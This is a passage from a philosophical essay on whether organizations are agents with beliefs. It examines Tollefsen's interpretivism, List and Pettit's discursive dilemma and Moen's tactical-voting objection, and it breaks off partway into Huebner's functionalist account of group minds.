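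Tollefsen also has a more general reason for starting from the practice. According to Ritchie's (2016) review of *Groups as Agents*, she thinks theories of mind should begin with how we make sense of one another, which we do without knowing anything about the other person's inner workings. Practices can be mistaken on a large scale, and people have ascribed anger to storms and generosity to rivers. Tollefsen allows for this. She says we seem disposed to apply the vocabulary of belief and desire to almost anything, but have developed a *successful* practice of doing so only in some cases. Her argument therefore relies on the practice's past success, and not merely on how people talk.

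### The argument in steps

Put together from these works, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People explain and predict what organizations do by ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to them.
2. These explanations and predictions often succeed, and they reveal patterns that people would otherwise miss.
3. Anyone who explains an organization in this way has to assume that it is rational and has a rational point of view.
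4. The success of the explanations justifies that assumption.
5. Anything that people can consistently and usefully interpret in this way is an intentional agent.
6. So some organizations are intentional agents.

Tollefsen gives the example of predicting what the Ford Motor Company will do if petrol prices rise. Ford wants to avoid losing money on its large vehicles, and it believes that people are less likely to buy them when petrol is expensive. A rational company with that desire and belief would discount the vehicles, so we can predict that Ford will.

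The example doesn't yet show why we should ascribe beliefs to Ford, because an economist with a demand curve would also expect large vehicles to get cheaper, without mentioning what anybody believes. The ascription starts to improve predictions when Ford's view of the market differs from the market itself. Suppose a faulty survey has convinced the company that its customers don't care about fuel costs. An observer who knows this will predict that Ford keeps its prices up, even though the demand curve implies that it should cut them. If Ford expects the price of petrol to fall again in two weeks, she will predict that it waits. No discovery about what Dennett's lectern "believed" would have changed anybody's prediction in this way.

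An interpreter can also set up a one-off situation in which the agent's actions will reveal what it thinks. Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, draws attention to this test, which Dennett called the Sherlock Holmes method. For example, a supplier that wants to know whether Ford expects petrol to stay expensive could offer it a cheap ten-year contract for parts that fit only large vehicles. If Ford turns the offer down for no other apparent reason, the supplier has some evidence that Ford expects petrol to stay expensive.

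The fifth premise is interpretivism, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Tollefsen defends it in *Interpreting Organizations*, building on Davidson and Dennett. According to Ritchie, the book offers no arguments for it, as Tollefsen openly acknowledges, adding that she is not the only writer on groups to rely on a theory of mind. That's fair, but it limits whom the book can persuade. Somebody who thinks beliefs must be inner states with the right causes and effects can accept the first four premises and still deny that Ford believes anything.

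### What a point of view is for

In *Interpreting Organizations*, Tollefsen describes a rational point of view as one from which an agent's actions make sense and from which the agent deliberates. She also calls it a "locus of authority and responsibility", so she means more by the term than the pattern an outsider finds.

A Ford manager deciding on the discount might love big trucks and want them priced as luxuries, but she still has to ask what Ford should do given its costs, contracts and plans for next year. She is deliberating from the company's point of view, much as Rovane deliberated from her department's. A salesman may reach the right answer before she does, but Ford hasn't decided until someone with authority over prices has. If dealers who bought at the old price complain, they complain to Ford, which owes them an answer even if the manager has since retired.

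A group's rational point of view is sometimes written down. Tollefsen's example is a navy whose ships occasionally open fire during a blockade. Its published rules of engagement set out the conditions under which it will fire on anyone it believes to have hostile intent. An observer can read them and understand why the navy fired on one ship and not another. Tollefsen says that the rules embody the navy's rational point of view. This standard is much less demanding than Rovane's, in which colleagues pool everything they consider relevant, and many more organizations meet it.

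But the richer notion poses some difficulty for the argument. Someone playing against a chess computer has to assume that it will choose good moves, but not that it deliberates or will answer for its moves. Similarly, interpreting Ford may not require us to assume more than that its conduct is rationally patterned, and successful predictions about discounts wouldn't justify assuming more. Tollefsen could reply that predicting is only part of what we do with organizations. We also ask them for reasons, point out inconsistencies and demand corrections, and these dealings succeed often enough that people continue them. If Ford changes a policy because a regulator has shown that it conflicts with another of Ford's policies, that is evidence of a point of view in the richer sense.

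### From "we must assume it" to "it is so"

A codebreaker has to assume that a page of letters hides a message, because otherwise she has nothing to look for. Her need for the assumption isn't evidence that it's true, since some pages are gibberish. But she has excellent evidence if she finds a key that turns the page into readable prose and also works on the next twenty pages, and none if she needs a new key for every line.

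Tollefsen's argument is best read in the same way. The evidence that Ford is rational comes from how well we can interpret it on that assumption, and how little the interpretation needs adjusting from one case to the next. Needing the assumption in order to interpret Ford doesn't show that it is true. Tollefsen words her claim carefully in a passage that Ritchie quotes, writing that if the assumption of rationality is justified for groups, this is "good grounds" for counting some of them as agents.

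The comparison fails in one respect. Whether somebody wrote a message on the codebreaker's page is a further fact, however well her key works, but interpretivists think there is no such further fact about belief. Dennett did not always go that far. In an early passage quoted in Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he says that an intentional system is anything towards which one can successfully adopt the intentional stance, and that success is a pragmatic matter, to be settled without asking whether the object *really* has beliefs. Tollefsen needs the constitutive claim that Dennett makes in *True Believers*.

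Others doubt that the practice succeeds as well as she thinks. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen argues that members often have an incentive to misstate their beliefs on questions they care less about, to get their way on the ones they care about more. In the pricing committee, Ben thinks that costs will rise but that customers won't accept an increase, so he is against raising prices. If he votes honestly, the committee affirms both conditions and prices go up. If he pretends to think that costs will stay level, he and Chloe form a majority on that question and the increase is rejected. The committee is then on record as believing that costs won't rise, although two of its three directors think they will. An observer who followed Dennett's working rule, and credited the company with the truths available to it, would get its belief wrong.

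The observer can still interpret the company. If it goes on to budget for level costs, the observer can ascribe a false belief to it and predict quite a lot of what it does. A more serious problem arises if everybody knows that the vote was tactical and half the departments ignore it, because then no single set of beliefs fits what the company does. How often that happens is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies between organizations.

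### Modest realism

Tollefsen calls her position modest realism. She thinks organizations really do have beliefs, but she has an undemanding idea of what having a belief involves. She describes propositional attitudes as dispositional states of whole systems, rather than internal states. On this view, Maria's belief that the shop shuts at five is her readiness to leave by half past four, to warn a friend who is dawdling, to be surprised if the lights are still on at six, and so on. Similarly, Ford's belief about petrol and large vehicles is its readiness to discount them, build fewer, and turn down the supplier's contract. The belief doesn't have to be in a particular memo or in the chief executive's head. Scientists can still look in brains or companies for the mechanisms that produce such dispositions.

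Ritchie asks whose interpretation counts. Tollefsen's emphasis on our actual practice suggests that the interpreters are ordinary people. But ordinary people make mistakes and disagree, which Ritchie takes as a reason to appeal to an idealised interpreter. This is a problem for Tollefsen, because an interpreter with unlimited reasoning power seems rather unlike the newspaper readers and prosecutors she started with.

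The gap may be smaller than it looks, because ordinary practice already allows for error. In 1994 a box of several thousand pages from the tobacco company Brown and Williamson arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a researcher in San Francisco. Glantz and his colleagues concluded from the documents that the company had known for more than thirty years that cigarettes were addictive, while denying it in public. People who had believed the denials would say that they had been wrong about what the company knew, not that the company acquired this knowledge when the box was opened. So people already accept that a better-informed interpreter could correct them about an organization's beliefs, and the idealised interpreter is the limiting case.

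### What she adds to Dennett

Tollefsen keeps the main elements of Dennett's theory. Interpretation comes first in the order of explanation, the interpreter begins by assuming rationality, and beliefs are patterns in what the whole system is disposed to do.

Dennett introduced the theory with people, animals, chess computers and thermostats. Organizations were not among his standard examples, but his definition doesn't exclude them. It makes something an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for explaining and predicting it, and it doesn't mention bodies or brains. Altner accordingly takes the theory to cover corporations, and lists several philosophers besides Tollefsen who have applied it to groups. But thermostats also qualify as intentional systems, so calling Ford one does little to distinguish it. On Altner's reading, a system is a "true believer" only if the stance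 works across a wide range of situations and the system's attitudes have rich connections with one another and with its surroundings. An organization might meet that standard to a greater or lesser degree.

According to Tollefsen, Austen Clark, one of the people on Altner's list, thought the analogy between people and corporations was so close that we should understand *people* on the model of corporations. On this view, someone who explains her action by citing a belief and a desire is issuing something like an official policy statement rather than reporting a cause inside her. Tollefsen argued in the other direction, from people to groups, but she now sees Clark's view as an early version of an idea she has come to share.

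Tollefsen takes most of what she adds to Dennett from Davidson. Dennett ascribes beliefs to dogs, but Davidson thought that only a creature able to interpret the speech of others could have beliefs. On his view, believing something requires understanding that one might be mistaken, and one gets that idea by comparing what one says with what other speakers say. An agent must therefore have a language that others can interpret, and must interpret them in turn.

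Dogs have trouble meeting this demand, but organizations meet it surprisingly well. They publish reports, reply to complaints, dispute what a contract means and retract statements that turn out to be false. Ford's employees do all the talking, and the company relies on their command of English, but a sentence counts as *Ford's* because the employee has the authority to speak for the company. If a spokeswoman contradicts company policy at a press conference, the company can correct her, and listeners then have to work out what Ford thinks from both statements and from what it does, as they would with a person who misspoke. This might not have satisfied Davidson, since it still seems to be the employees who understand that one might be mistaken.

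Having a language also makes an agent answerable, meaning that others can ask it for its reasons and criticise them. Nobody can do this with a thermostat, however well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour. Altner gives the example of Samsung, which recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone within weeks of launching it. Gregory Lee, then a chief executive there, signed a letter in three American newspapers saying that "we" had fallen short of a promise and would do better. Lee may have had nothing to do with designing the phone, and customers would have cared little about his private regret unless the company changed its procedures. The letter makes sense as Samsung's answer to a complaint against the company.

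### Evolution, rules and offices

Dennett appeals to evolution to explain why an interpreter should expect people to be rational. Creatures that were usually wrong about where the food and the predators were would not have left many descendants, so people very likely have mostly true beliefs and want mostly what is good for them. There is no comparable reason to expect organizations in general to be rational. Competition may provide some reason in the case of car makers, since a company that keeps misjudging its costs will eventually go bankrupt. But a tax office faces no such competition, and a company with a valuable patent can survive years of foolish decisions.

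Organizations instead have rules and offices, which people designed. These can make an organization more reliable than any person. A bank whose software checks every deposit will detect patterns that a clerk would miss. But they can also fail in ways that have no close parallel in a healthy human being. Tollefsen quotes the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001: "The FBI lacked the ability to know what it knew". The FBI's information was spread across offices that had no effective way of sharing it. *Organizations as Actors* argues that we should expect disunity in large organizations, because interests conflict and people who act on someone else's behalf have their own aims. If a company pays its branch managers by sales volume, they may sell to customers who will never pay, whatever head office wants. An interpreter who treats the company as one rational agent will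 be puzzled by these sales, which the bonus scheme explains.

It is also harder to say what an organization ought to want. With people and animals, the interpreter can start by assuming they want food, safety and company. As Altner points out, she needs a special explanation only when she ascribes a desire that is unusual for that kind of creature. Organizations don't even share a desire to survive. The committee that runs an Olympic Games, for example, is supposed to dissolve when the Games are over. The interpreter has to look up an organization's purpose in a charter or infer it from what the organization does, and the two may not match. Altner stresses that organizations can respond to reasons but are also tools, which their owners may redesign or break up if they stop serving their purpose. An interpretation that has worked for years can therefore quickly become wrong when new owners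 take over.

Offices also matter because a group may be unable to decide anything until an official acts. In an example that Brouwer and colleagues take from Brian Epstein, the board of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority can set subway fares only after an official who isn't a member has called it into session with a gavel. If he hasn't done so, the board decides nothing, even if all its members agree on a fare increase and don't realise that their agreement has no effect. Maria, by contrast, can make up her mind without an official's involvement. Tollefsen's account handles the case fairly well, because it treats authority as part of what a point of view is. But the case shows that an interpreter of organizations has to know some institutional facts that an interpreter of persons doesn't need.

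The interpreter also needs some history. Stoutland (2008) argues that people can't create a collective agent just by getting together and doing something. Two friends can found a company in an afternoon, but only because companies already exist and other people know what to expect of them. On the new company's first day, the interpreter's confidence in it rests entirely on her experience of similar companies.

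This suggests that an interpreter can reasonably assume by default that people are rational, but has to check that assumption case by case for organizations. Tollefsen can accept that, since she claims only that *some* groups are agents. But it makes it harder to defend her claim that interpreting groups is just an extension of interpreting individuals.

### Ascriptions that change the organization

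In *Shaping the Institutional Mind*, Tollefsen offers a new explanation of why the practice of ascribing attitudes works. She draws on Victoria McGeer, who argues that the practice regulates people as well as detecting attitudes they already have. If Tollefsen tells a friend that she intends to go to the gym with him the next morning, he will expect her and can reproach her if she stays in bed. This gives her a new reason to turn up and makes her easier to predict.

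Her main organizational example of this is *United States v. Bank of New England*. As she tells it, three tellers each handled cheques worth less than 10,000 dollars for the same customer. Together the cheques exceeded 10,000 dollars, the limit above which the law required banks to report cash transfers. The tellers' supervisor knew the rule but didn't know about the transactions. No employee knew that the bank had to file a report, and the employees were acquitted, but the court convicted the bank. It added together what the employees knew and credited the bank with knowing what followed from the total. Banks responded with new software, procedures and staff training, so most can now identify such deposits.

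The case does not fit the original argument well. Before the ruling, the intentional stance would have given the court's ascription only weak support. A law-abiding bank that knew about the total would have reported it. This bank didn't, so an interpreter would have concluded either that it was breaking the law on purpose or that it did not know. Tollefsen agrees that the court wasn't identifying a mental state that already existed. The court held banks to a norm, and they changed until the ascription fitted them.

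If that is typical, we create some of the success that the second premise cites. This need not defeat the argument. Parents talk to babies as if they had intentions long before they really do, and the children come to have them. A belief that an agent acquired because others expected it to have one is still a belief. But success then shows at most that there is an agent now, and it matters a great deal what exactly the expectations have changed. Tollefsen no longer takes a position on this. She says her view of ascription can remain agnostic about whether institutions have minds, because when we ascribe attitudes to them, we may be regulating only the minds and behaviour of individual people.

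## Why interpret the group rather than its members?

Tollefsen now allows that talk about what a bank knows may only be a way of regulating its employees. If so, an observer could interpret the employees instead. Similarly, an observer who stops predicting a company from its own beliefs and desires can turn to its directors, who are agents too. She takes the intentional stance towards each of them and works out what they will do together. Moen describes this as taking the physical stance towards the group, because the physical parts of a group are people. The same method is hopeless for a human being, because the observer would have to work from neurons, which have no beliefs or desires. A critic who prefers to interpret the members can grant that the company's conduct looks rational and still call its own attitudes redundant, because the members' attitudes already explain everything it does.

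List and Pettit reply that the members' attitudes do not settle what the group thinks. Their main evidence is the pattern of votes in the pricing committee, which they call the discursive dilemma. Ana accepts both that costs will rise and that customers will accept a price increase. Ben accepts only the first claim, and Chloe only the second. A majority therefore accepts each claim, but a majority also rejects the claim that both are true. An observer who assumes that the committee thinks whatever most of its members think will ascribe to it three beliefs that cannot all be true.

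### Why the committee can't just follow the majority

One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would avoid the problem. List and Pettit proved that, unless one member dictates the result, no rule for connected propositions like these can meet four conditions, which Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out as follows:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are consistent and complete.
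- Collective rationality: the group's resulting opinions are consistent and complete too.
- Anonymity: everyone's opinions have equal weight.
- Systematicity: the group's view of a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition, and depends on it in the same way for every proposition.

The proof is short for the three directors. Ana and Ben support P, Ana and Chloe support Q, and Ben and Chloe support the denial of "P and Q", so each proposition has two supporters. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who the two supporters are, and systematicity means that the rule must treat all three propositions alike. If the rule accepts all three, the committee contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, the committee denies P and denies Q but affirms that both are true, which is also a contradiction.

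So the committee has to give something up. It could require more than a simple majority. With *k* propositions, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. Fewer than one member in *k* then rejects each proposition the group accepts, so the objectors together can't make up the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts everything the group accepts, and since her views are consistent, the group's are too. But with three propositions and three directors, this threshold requires unanimity, and our committee would have no opinion on any of the propositions.

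The group could also rely on its members disagreeing in a more orderly way. If the directors could stand in a line so that the supporters of each proposition were all on one side and its opponents on the other, the majority would always agree with whoever stood in the middle. These directors can't be lined up this way, because Chloe would have to be at an end for P, Ben for Q and Ana for the conjunction, and a line has only two ends. List and Pettit see no good reason to expect that discussion will usually remove such disagreements. They also reject giving some members' opinions more weight, partly because the group would lose information that the others have.

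This leaves systematicity. The committee can decide by premises, as its standing procedure requires, which makes its views consistent but commits it to a conjunction that most directors reject. If it instead decides by conclusion, it rejects "P and Q" and must also reject P or Q to stay consistent, but the rule does not determine which. If a shareholder asks why prices are not changing, the committee has no reason to give. List and Pettit also consider adopting whichever consistent set of opinions departs least from the members' votes. That rule needs a tie-breaker here, because accepting everything, adopting Ben's opinions and adopting Chloe's each produce four disagreements with those votes.

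The same three people with the same opinions can therefore raise prices under one rule and leave them alone under another. In other cases the group can accept a proposition that *nobody* believes. Pettit imagines three members who agree that an action is right if and only if three conditions hold. Each member thinks a different condition fails, so all three oppose the action. But if the group votes on each condition separately, every condition passes by two votes to one and the group approves the action. A division of labour can produce the same result. If one team of experts decides on "p" and another on "if p then q", the group may infer "q" even though both teams reject it, because each doubts the premise that the other decides.

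List and Pettit say that a group's attitudes and actions supervene on its members' contributions, so the group cannot change its mind unless something changes in what the members contribute. The group's attitudes depend on these contributions taken together, so it can believe that prices should rise even if no majority, or even no single member, believes it. The contributions must also include keeping to the rule, because the directors' opinions alone are compatible with either decision.

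The critic can accept all this. Someone who knows the directors' opinions and the rule can calculate the decision without ascribing any beliefs to the committee, just as she can calculate an election result. The discursive dilemma shows that a group's view is not a simple summary of its members' views, but a further argument is needed to show that the output of the rule is a belief.

### What the output has to do

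List and Pettit look for that argument in what the group does with its conclusions. They hold any agent to three kinds of standards. Its attitudes must fit the facts, so the pricing committee should change its forecast if suppliers announce lower prices. Its attitudes must also fit one another, as the rule for connected propositions requires. And they must lead to appropriate action, which a group can take only if it has members who can act on its behalf. A committee that concluded that prices should rise, recorded this in its minutes and then ignored it would hardly count as believing it.

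A group that does better than this treats its earlier conclusions as premises for new ones. Once the committee has accepted that costs will rise, it cannot budget for unchanged costs without reopening the question, whichever directors attend the budget meeting. This is especially clear in the procedure Pettit favours, in which the members vote, look at the results together and, if the group's judgements conflict, discuss which to give up. List and Pettit regard the members in such a discussion as parts of a group mind that is checking its own attitudes.

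Moen thinks this gives the group too much credit. He sees the discussion as strategic bargaining between people who each want a particular result, which ordinary decision theory can explain without a group mind. No doubt some meetings are like that. But if Ben argues that the committee should keep P because it has already given P to the auditors as its forecast, he is appealing to the committee's own commitment, and Chloe has to answer him on those terms even if she voted against P. An observer who ignored the committee's earlier commitments would have trouble following the conversation. Moen could reply that the commitments are facts about the directors' situation, which they take into account as they would a deadline. That is a reasonable reply, but in making it he would concede that the directors' private opinions and wishes alone can't explain their behaviour.

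### Three ways to be a fiction

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes three views on which groups are not really agents, and rejects them all. The first is that group agents are expressive fictions, because talk of what a group thinks is metaphor. Quinton's remark about the industrial working class is an example of this view. The second is that they are pragmatic fictions, because the agency we ascribe to the group really belongs to some individual or set of individuals. The third is that they are theoretical fictions, because our best theory of the social world can do without them.

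The three standards answer the claim that all such talk is metaphor, and they also show when it is. A newspaper may report that the bond market wants the government to cut spending after many traders have sold the government's bonds, each to avoid a loss, and the price has fallen. The price may reflect the evidence very well, but nobody trades on the market's behalf, and the market has no way to notice that two of its "opinions" conflict and decide which to drop. Arbitrage removes many inconsistencies, as List pointed out about betting markets, but only because individual traders profit from them. If the government does cut spending, the market won't do anything further to promote the goal the newspaper ascribed to it. We can translate the report into claims about traders and prices without losing anything. The pricing committee is different because its members act in its name and it has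 a procedure for keeping its views consistent.

In some groups, the group's agency really does belong to particular people. If a founder decides everything, the company's attitudes are hers, and List and Pettit would agree that there is no second agent. The same is true of a company that has authorised a spokeswoman to think whatever she likes on its behalf. The members could instead tell her what to say by majority vote, but according to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency*, List and Pettit reject this model because majority instructions can be inconsistent. The spokeswoman for our committee would have to contradict herself. If she follows the premises instead, she may be speaking for a view that neither she nor most of the directors hold. List and Pettit also reject the idea that a group has a life of its own apart from its members.

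The claim that social theory can do without group agents restates the redundancy objection, and consistent voting rules don't answer it. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) asks, in direct response to List and Pettit, whether groups are agents or fictions. In earlier papers he raises a more specific challenge, that members may prevent the voting rule from working as intended.

### Voters who know the rule

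Ben believes P but votes against it tactically, which defeats the rule of deciding by premises. He starts from the decision to keep prices where they are and chooses the forecast of level costs to suit it, although the committee appears to have reasoned from the forecast to the decision.

Moen's own example is a committee that grants a lecturer tenure only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher, and he uses it to argue that such tactics make the rule irrelevant. He borrows a distinction from Dietrich and List between members who care about the group's conclusion and members who care about its reasons. He also assumes that they know how many others will support each proposition. For the pricing committee, his results look like this:

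| | Ben and Chloe vote honestly | They care only about the conclusion | They care only about the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee decides by premises | Raise prices | Don't raise prices | Raise prices |
| Committee decides by conclusion | Don't raise prices | Don't raise prices | Raise prices |

If the directors vote honestly regardless of the consequences, the decision depends on the rule, as List and Pettit say. But if they vote to get what they care about, both rules give the same decision. Moen concludes that the members' preferences determine the outcome, not the group's supposed reasoning.

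Part of this result is doubtful. Suppose the committee votes only on the conclusion, "P and Q", and Ben cares only about the committee's reasons. Moen expects him to vote for "P and Q" so that the committee will accept P, as he does. But it will then also accept Q, which he thinks is false. Ben would do better if the committee rejected the conjunction because of Q alone, which the rule allows. Unless we know whether the committee would reject P, Q or both, we can't say that he has a reason to misstate his view.

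Where the directors care only about the conclusion, Moen is right about the decision, but the rule still affects what the committee believes. Ben has a reason to lie about costs only if the committee decides by premises, and only that committee will put a false forecast on record and perhaps budget for it. An observer who interprets the members also can't predict which false forecast it will be. Ben alone might vote tactically against P, Chloe alone might vote tactically against Q, or both might do so, in which case the committee will reject both premises. Any of these would block the increase, and in each case no director could gain by changing only their own vote, so game theory alone can't predict which will happen.

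In Moen's most striking case, a political party denies something all its members believe. Three members are deciding whether to support cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions. They will support the policy if emissions cause global warming, cuts won't harm the economy, and cuts won't intolerably restrict liberty. All three accept that emissions cause warming. One doubts the claim about the economy and another the claim about liberty, so honest votes would produce a majority for every premise and the party would support the policy. The two doubters want to prevent that, so they vote against all three premises, and the party denies that emissions cause warming. An interpreter who assumes that the party believes the truths available to it will wrongly conclude that it accepts this claim.

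The doubters could have blocked the policy without denying anything obvious. The one who worries about the economy only needed to vote against the premise about liberty, where the other doubter would have given her a majority. Moen suggests elsewhere that members may lie as a precaution, in case others change their minds or are lying too, but denying a well-known fact is risky for a party that has to defend its reasons in public. The example shows that a group can fail the standard of fitting the facts even when every member meets it, but it gives less reason to think that this happens often.

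### Does the group-level account still predict?

Whether to interpret the group or its members depends on what the observer is trying to predict. Before the pricing committee meets, she will wrongly expect it to accept P, while a colleague who knows that Ben hates price increases will correctly expect it not to. After the meeting, the colleague's advantage shrinks. If the committee's record binds the company, the observer can use the committee's false belief to predict that the company's buyers will turn down a contract that protects against rising costs. Her colleague would get this wrong if she relied only on the directors' opinions.

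Moen denies that we can treat a group's false belief as an agent's ordinary mistake when it results from members voting tactically. When a person believes something false, an interpreter can look for something in her surroundings that misled her, but here the cause lies within the group, and the evidence may be plain to everyone. List and Pettit call members the eyes and ears of their group, but members, unlike a person's eyes, can misreport what they see in order to influence what the group does next.

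But Moen himself describes a person who makes a very similar mistake. Linda wants to keep consuming as much as she does, so she states that greenhouse gases don't cause warming, despite overwhelming evidence that they do. We can easily interpret her. She denies a premise because she doesn't want to accept the conclusion, and we can predict that she will find fault with the next report too. An observer could say the same of the party. Moen answers that there are no smaller agents inside Linda who plot to control what she says. He points out that in the economist Thomas Schelling's work on people who outwit their own temptations, the strategies belong to the whole person. Someone who thinks, as Rovane does, that one human being can contain two agents will find this contrast less sharp. An interpretivist can reply more simply that what goes on inside Linda or the party matters only if it affects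 the pattern in their conduct.

It often does make a difference. Linda's wish to keep consuming is likely to affect what she says in many situations. The party's "wish" to avoid the policy lasts only as long as two members with different worries happen to want the same result. They may disagree on the next question, and the party will then seem to want something unrelated. This is the more damaging version of Moen's objection. An agent can have a single false belief, but if a different coalition changes the premises at every meeting, each decision will need its own explanation, and interpreting the group will save very little effort.

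List and Pettit want a theory that works for "real people, who behave strategically when this is expedient", so they suggest designing groups whose members have no motive to vote tactically. Deciding by premises achieves this if all the members care about the reasons, and deciding by conclusion achieves it if they all care about the conclusion. Moen replies that the members' preferences would still determine the outcome, but that does not seem to rule out an independent group view. If Ben and Chloe care about getting the reasons right and so let the committee raise prices against their own judgement, the committee has exactly the kind of independent view that List and Pettit had in mind, even though the members' preferences explain why they let it have that view.

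A more serious problem is that members often care about different things. Dietrich and List showed that any rule removing every incentive to lie, whatever the members care about, must either let one person dictate or sometimes overrule a unanimous group. List and Pettit also suggest changing what members care about, by creating a culture in which people approve of honest votes and disapprove of tactical ones. Moen objects that colleagues can disapprove of a lie only if they know what the voter really thinks, and may not want to if most of them like the result.

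These obstacles are probably smaller in groups that discuss a question before they vote. A member of a tenure committee who has praised the candidate's research for half an hour will find it awkward to vote that her research is poor. Voting tactically also becomes less attractive when a group uses the same premise repeatedly. Ben's lie about costs blocks the price increase, but it also commits the company to a budget that he expects to fail. If he has to work with that budget, he may prefer to argue against the increase openly. Moen's objection is strongest for a secret ballot on a single question, because neither consideration applies there.

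The exchange also depends on how many members there are. It is easy to interpret three directors separately, and someone who knows them well may hardly ever need to ask what the committee thinks. This is awkward for List and Pettit's main example, because the small committee that makes the discursive dilemma easy to understand is also the group whose members are easiest to interpret. Nobody could predict how a company with thirty thousand employees would respond to higher petrol prices by working out each employee's beliefs, wishes and tactics, but its published policy may be enough. Pettit and Frank Jackson have argued that explanations at higher and lower levels can complement each other. Moen accepts this in general but thinks that the group-level explanation often adds nothing. He has shown that this can happen, and that interpreters of groups should look out for it. His cases don't support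 eliminating group agency altogether, because they don't show how often tactical voting spoils the interpretation of large organisations with binding records. Someone would have to measure that, perhaps starting with simulated votes.

### What counts as doing it properly?

Ben's vote is a lie only if members voting on P are supposed to report whether they believe it. A judge who votes that a contract existed, though she thinks it did not, has violated the duties of her office. But a member of parliament who supports a clause she dislikes in return for support on another bill may only be doing her job. So an interpreter can't identify the tactical votes until she knows the group's norms. The philosopher Herlinde Pauer-Studer argues in *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* that List and Pettit leave such norms out of their basic conception of an agent.

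On that conception, an agent has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on the result. Pauer-Studer calls this a functional conception, though it is disputed whether List and Pettit are functionalists. The robot that stands cylinders upright satisfies it. Later, List and Pettit say that group agents also reason and reflect critically on their own judgements. Pauer-Studer objects that List and Pettit add these capacities to the original conception without showing how they fit with it.

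She illustrates the gap with a hungry man who walks to a café. His hunger and his belief that the café sells food explain the walk. But he can also ask whether he should go, given that he could cook something healthier at home. If he goes because he judges the walk worthwhile, his hunger is a reason for going as well as a cause of it. The robot never faces that question. Its program determines how it turns its states into movements, and if the program fails, nothing else about the robot can repair it. A group has to choose how to turn its members' judgements into decisions, and it can choose badly.

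Pauer-Studer draws on two theories of individual agency to explain what makes a choice good or bad. Christine Korsgaard compares agents to houses. A shabby house is still a house, but something without walls or a roof isn't, so the standards for a good house are connected with what a house is. David Velleman thinks agents aim to do what makes sense to them. Pauer-Studer adds that what makes sense depends on the agent's values and projects, which she calls its normative identity. She doesn't follow Korsgaard in trying to derive morality from agency, since people who act badly are still agents.

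A group's normative identity comes mostly from its constitution, which makes it a bank, a university or a charity and gives it legal duties and aims. This helps to explain why a voting rule can suit one group and not another. A court owes the losing party its reasons, so voting only on the conclusion, without settling the premises, would suit it poorly. Friends choosing a restaurant owe nobody an explanation and can simply vote on the restaurant. In List and Pettit's theory, voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion are both ways of turning members' judgements into group judgements, and Pauer-Studer can explain why a court should prefer the first.

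It is less clear that Pauer-Studer's account refutes a functional one. She says that responsiveness to reasons can't have a purely functional description because it is normative, but a functionalist will deny that. He may say that a court is responsive to reasons if it tends to check its procedures against its charter, correct them when they conflict and explain itself when someone complains. Rovane argues that no set of tendencies captures what it is to fall short of one's own standards, and if she is right, that would support Pauer-Studer. Moen can also accept most of what Pauer-Studer says about constitutions. He already counts the voting rule as part of the members' environment and could treat the charter the same way, as something that individual judges know about and take into account.

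Pauer-Studer also thinks that an agent must already exist before it can judge which procedure would suit it. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds a related puzzle in Pettit's view that a collection of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group. It is hard to see how a collection could undertake anything without already being an agent. The obvious solution is for the founders to take the first step as individuals. Two friends draw up a company's articles on their own behalf, and the company can later use the procedure they chose to replace it with a better one. This removes the circularity but requires a small concession to Moen, because on the day the friends sign the articles, an observer can explain why the company has its procedures only by interpreting the friends.

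## Does a group's outward behaviour settle what it believes and intends?

On most interpretivist accounts, what an ideally placed outsider could observe about a company is enough to settle what it believes. Functionalists disagree, because two companies could behave alike while only one had anything inside it that worked like a belief. Philosophers have long had the same dispute about people and machines, but it is harder to settle for groups, partly because it isn't obvious what counts as inside a group.

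### Causal roles

Strohmaier gives the functionalist principle the same form as the interpretivist one: something has propositional attitudes exactly when some of its states have the right functional profiles. A state's functional profile is a full list of its causal roles, covering what brings it about, which other states it combines with, and what it leads to.

Seeing drops on the window makes Maria believe that it is raining, and seeing a dry pavement ends that belief. The belief makes her pick up an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, or go into the garden if she wants to bring in the washing. According to functionalists, any state that has these causes and effects is a belief that it is raining.

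This looks circular, since the description of the belief mentions a desire. Functionalists avoid the circle by using a Ramsey sentence, which replaces the names of attitudes with variables. A short one might read: "There are states *x* and *y* such that evidence of rain causes *x*, and *x* and *y* together cause the agent to carry an umbrella." Here *x* stands for the belief and *y* for the desire to stay dry. A complete theory would describe the roles of all the attitudes at once, without using any mental words.

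The sentence doesn't mention neurons either, so in principle anything with the right causal organisation could have beliefs. In 1978 Ned Block imagined the population of China linked up to function as a single brain. He meant this as an objection to functionalism, but in 1986 D. H. M. Brooks accepted that a city could be the functional equivalent of a brain. A company is a more ordinary candidate. Suppose market research puts it into a state which, together with its desire for profit, causes it to open shops in Poland. That state may be a belief that the company can make money there.

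The functionalist requires an actual state that plays the role of the belief, perhaps a forecast that the planners use or an understanding among the directors. If the shops opened only because three managers each wanted to live in Warsaw, then on this view the company had no such belief, even if an outsider who ascribed one would have predicted the openings correctly.

### Huebner's group minds

Bryce Huebner's *Macrocognition* (2014) presents the most detailed functionalist theory of group minds. As Tollefsen explains in her review, Huebner keeps the intentional stance but asks what has to be inside a group for the stance to work. He pictures an individual mind as a collection of specialised subsystems that evolution put together haphazardly. Making an espresso, for example, divides into smaller and smaller tasks, and the simplest parts of the system do no more than an on/off switch.

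On his view, a group has a mind only if it has the same sort of architecture and behaves flexibly enough for the intentional stance to predict it well. Separate units of people and their equipment must each handle a particular task. Local links between the units must combine their results into larger representations. Each link must use a "trading language", a limited shared vocabulary that lets one unit use another's results without understanding how it got them. In a crime scene investigation, for example, a pathologist's time of death and a technician's fingerprint match can both go into one account of what happened, although neither specialist could do the other's job.

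Huebner also describes three situations in which we shouldn't ascribe a mind to a group:

- The organisation exists to carry out the goals of a few powerful or intelligent people.
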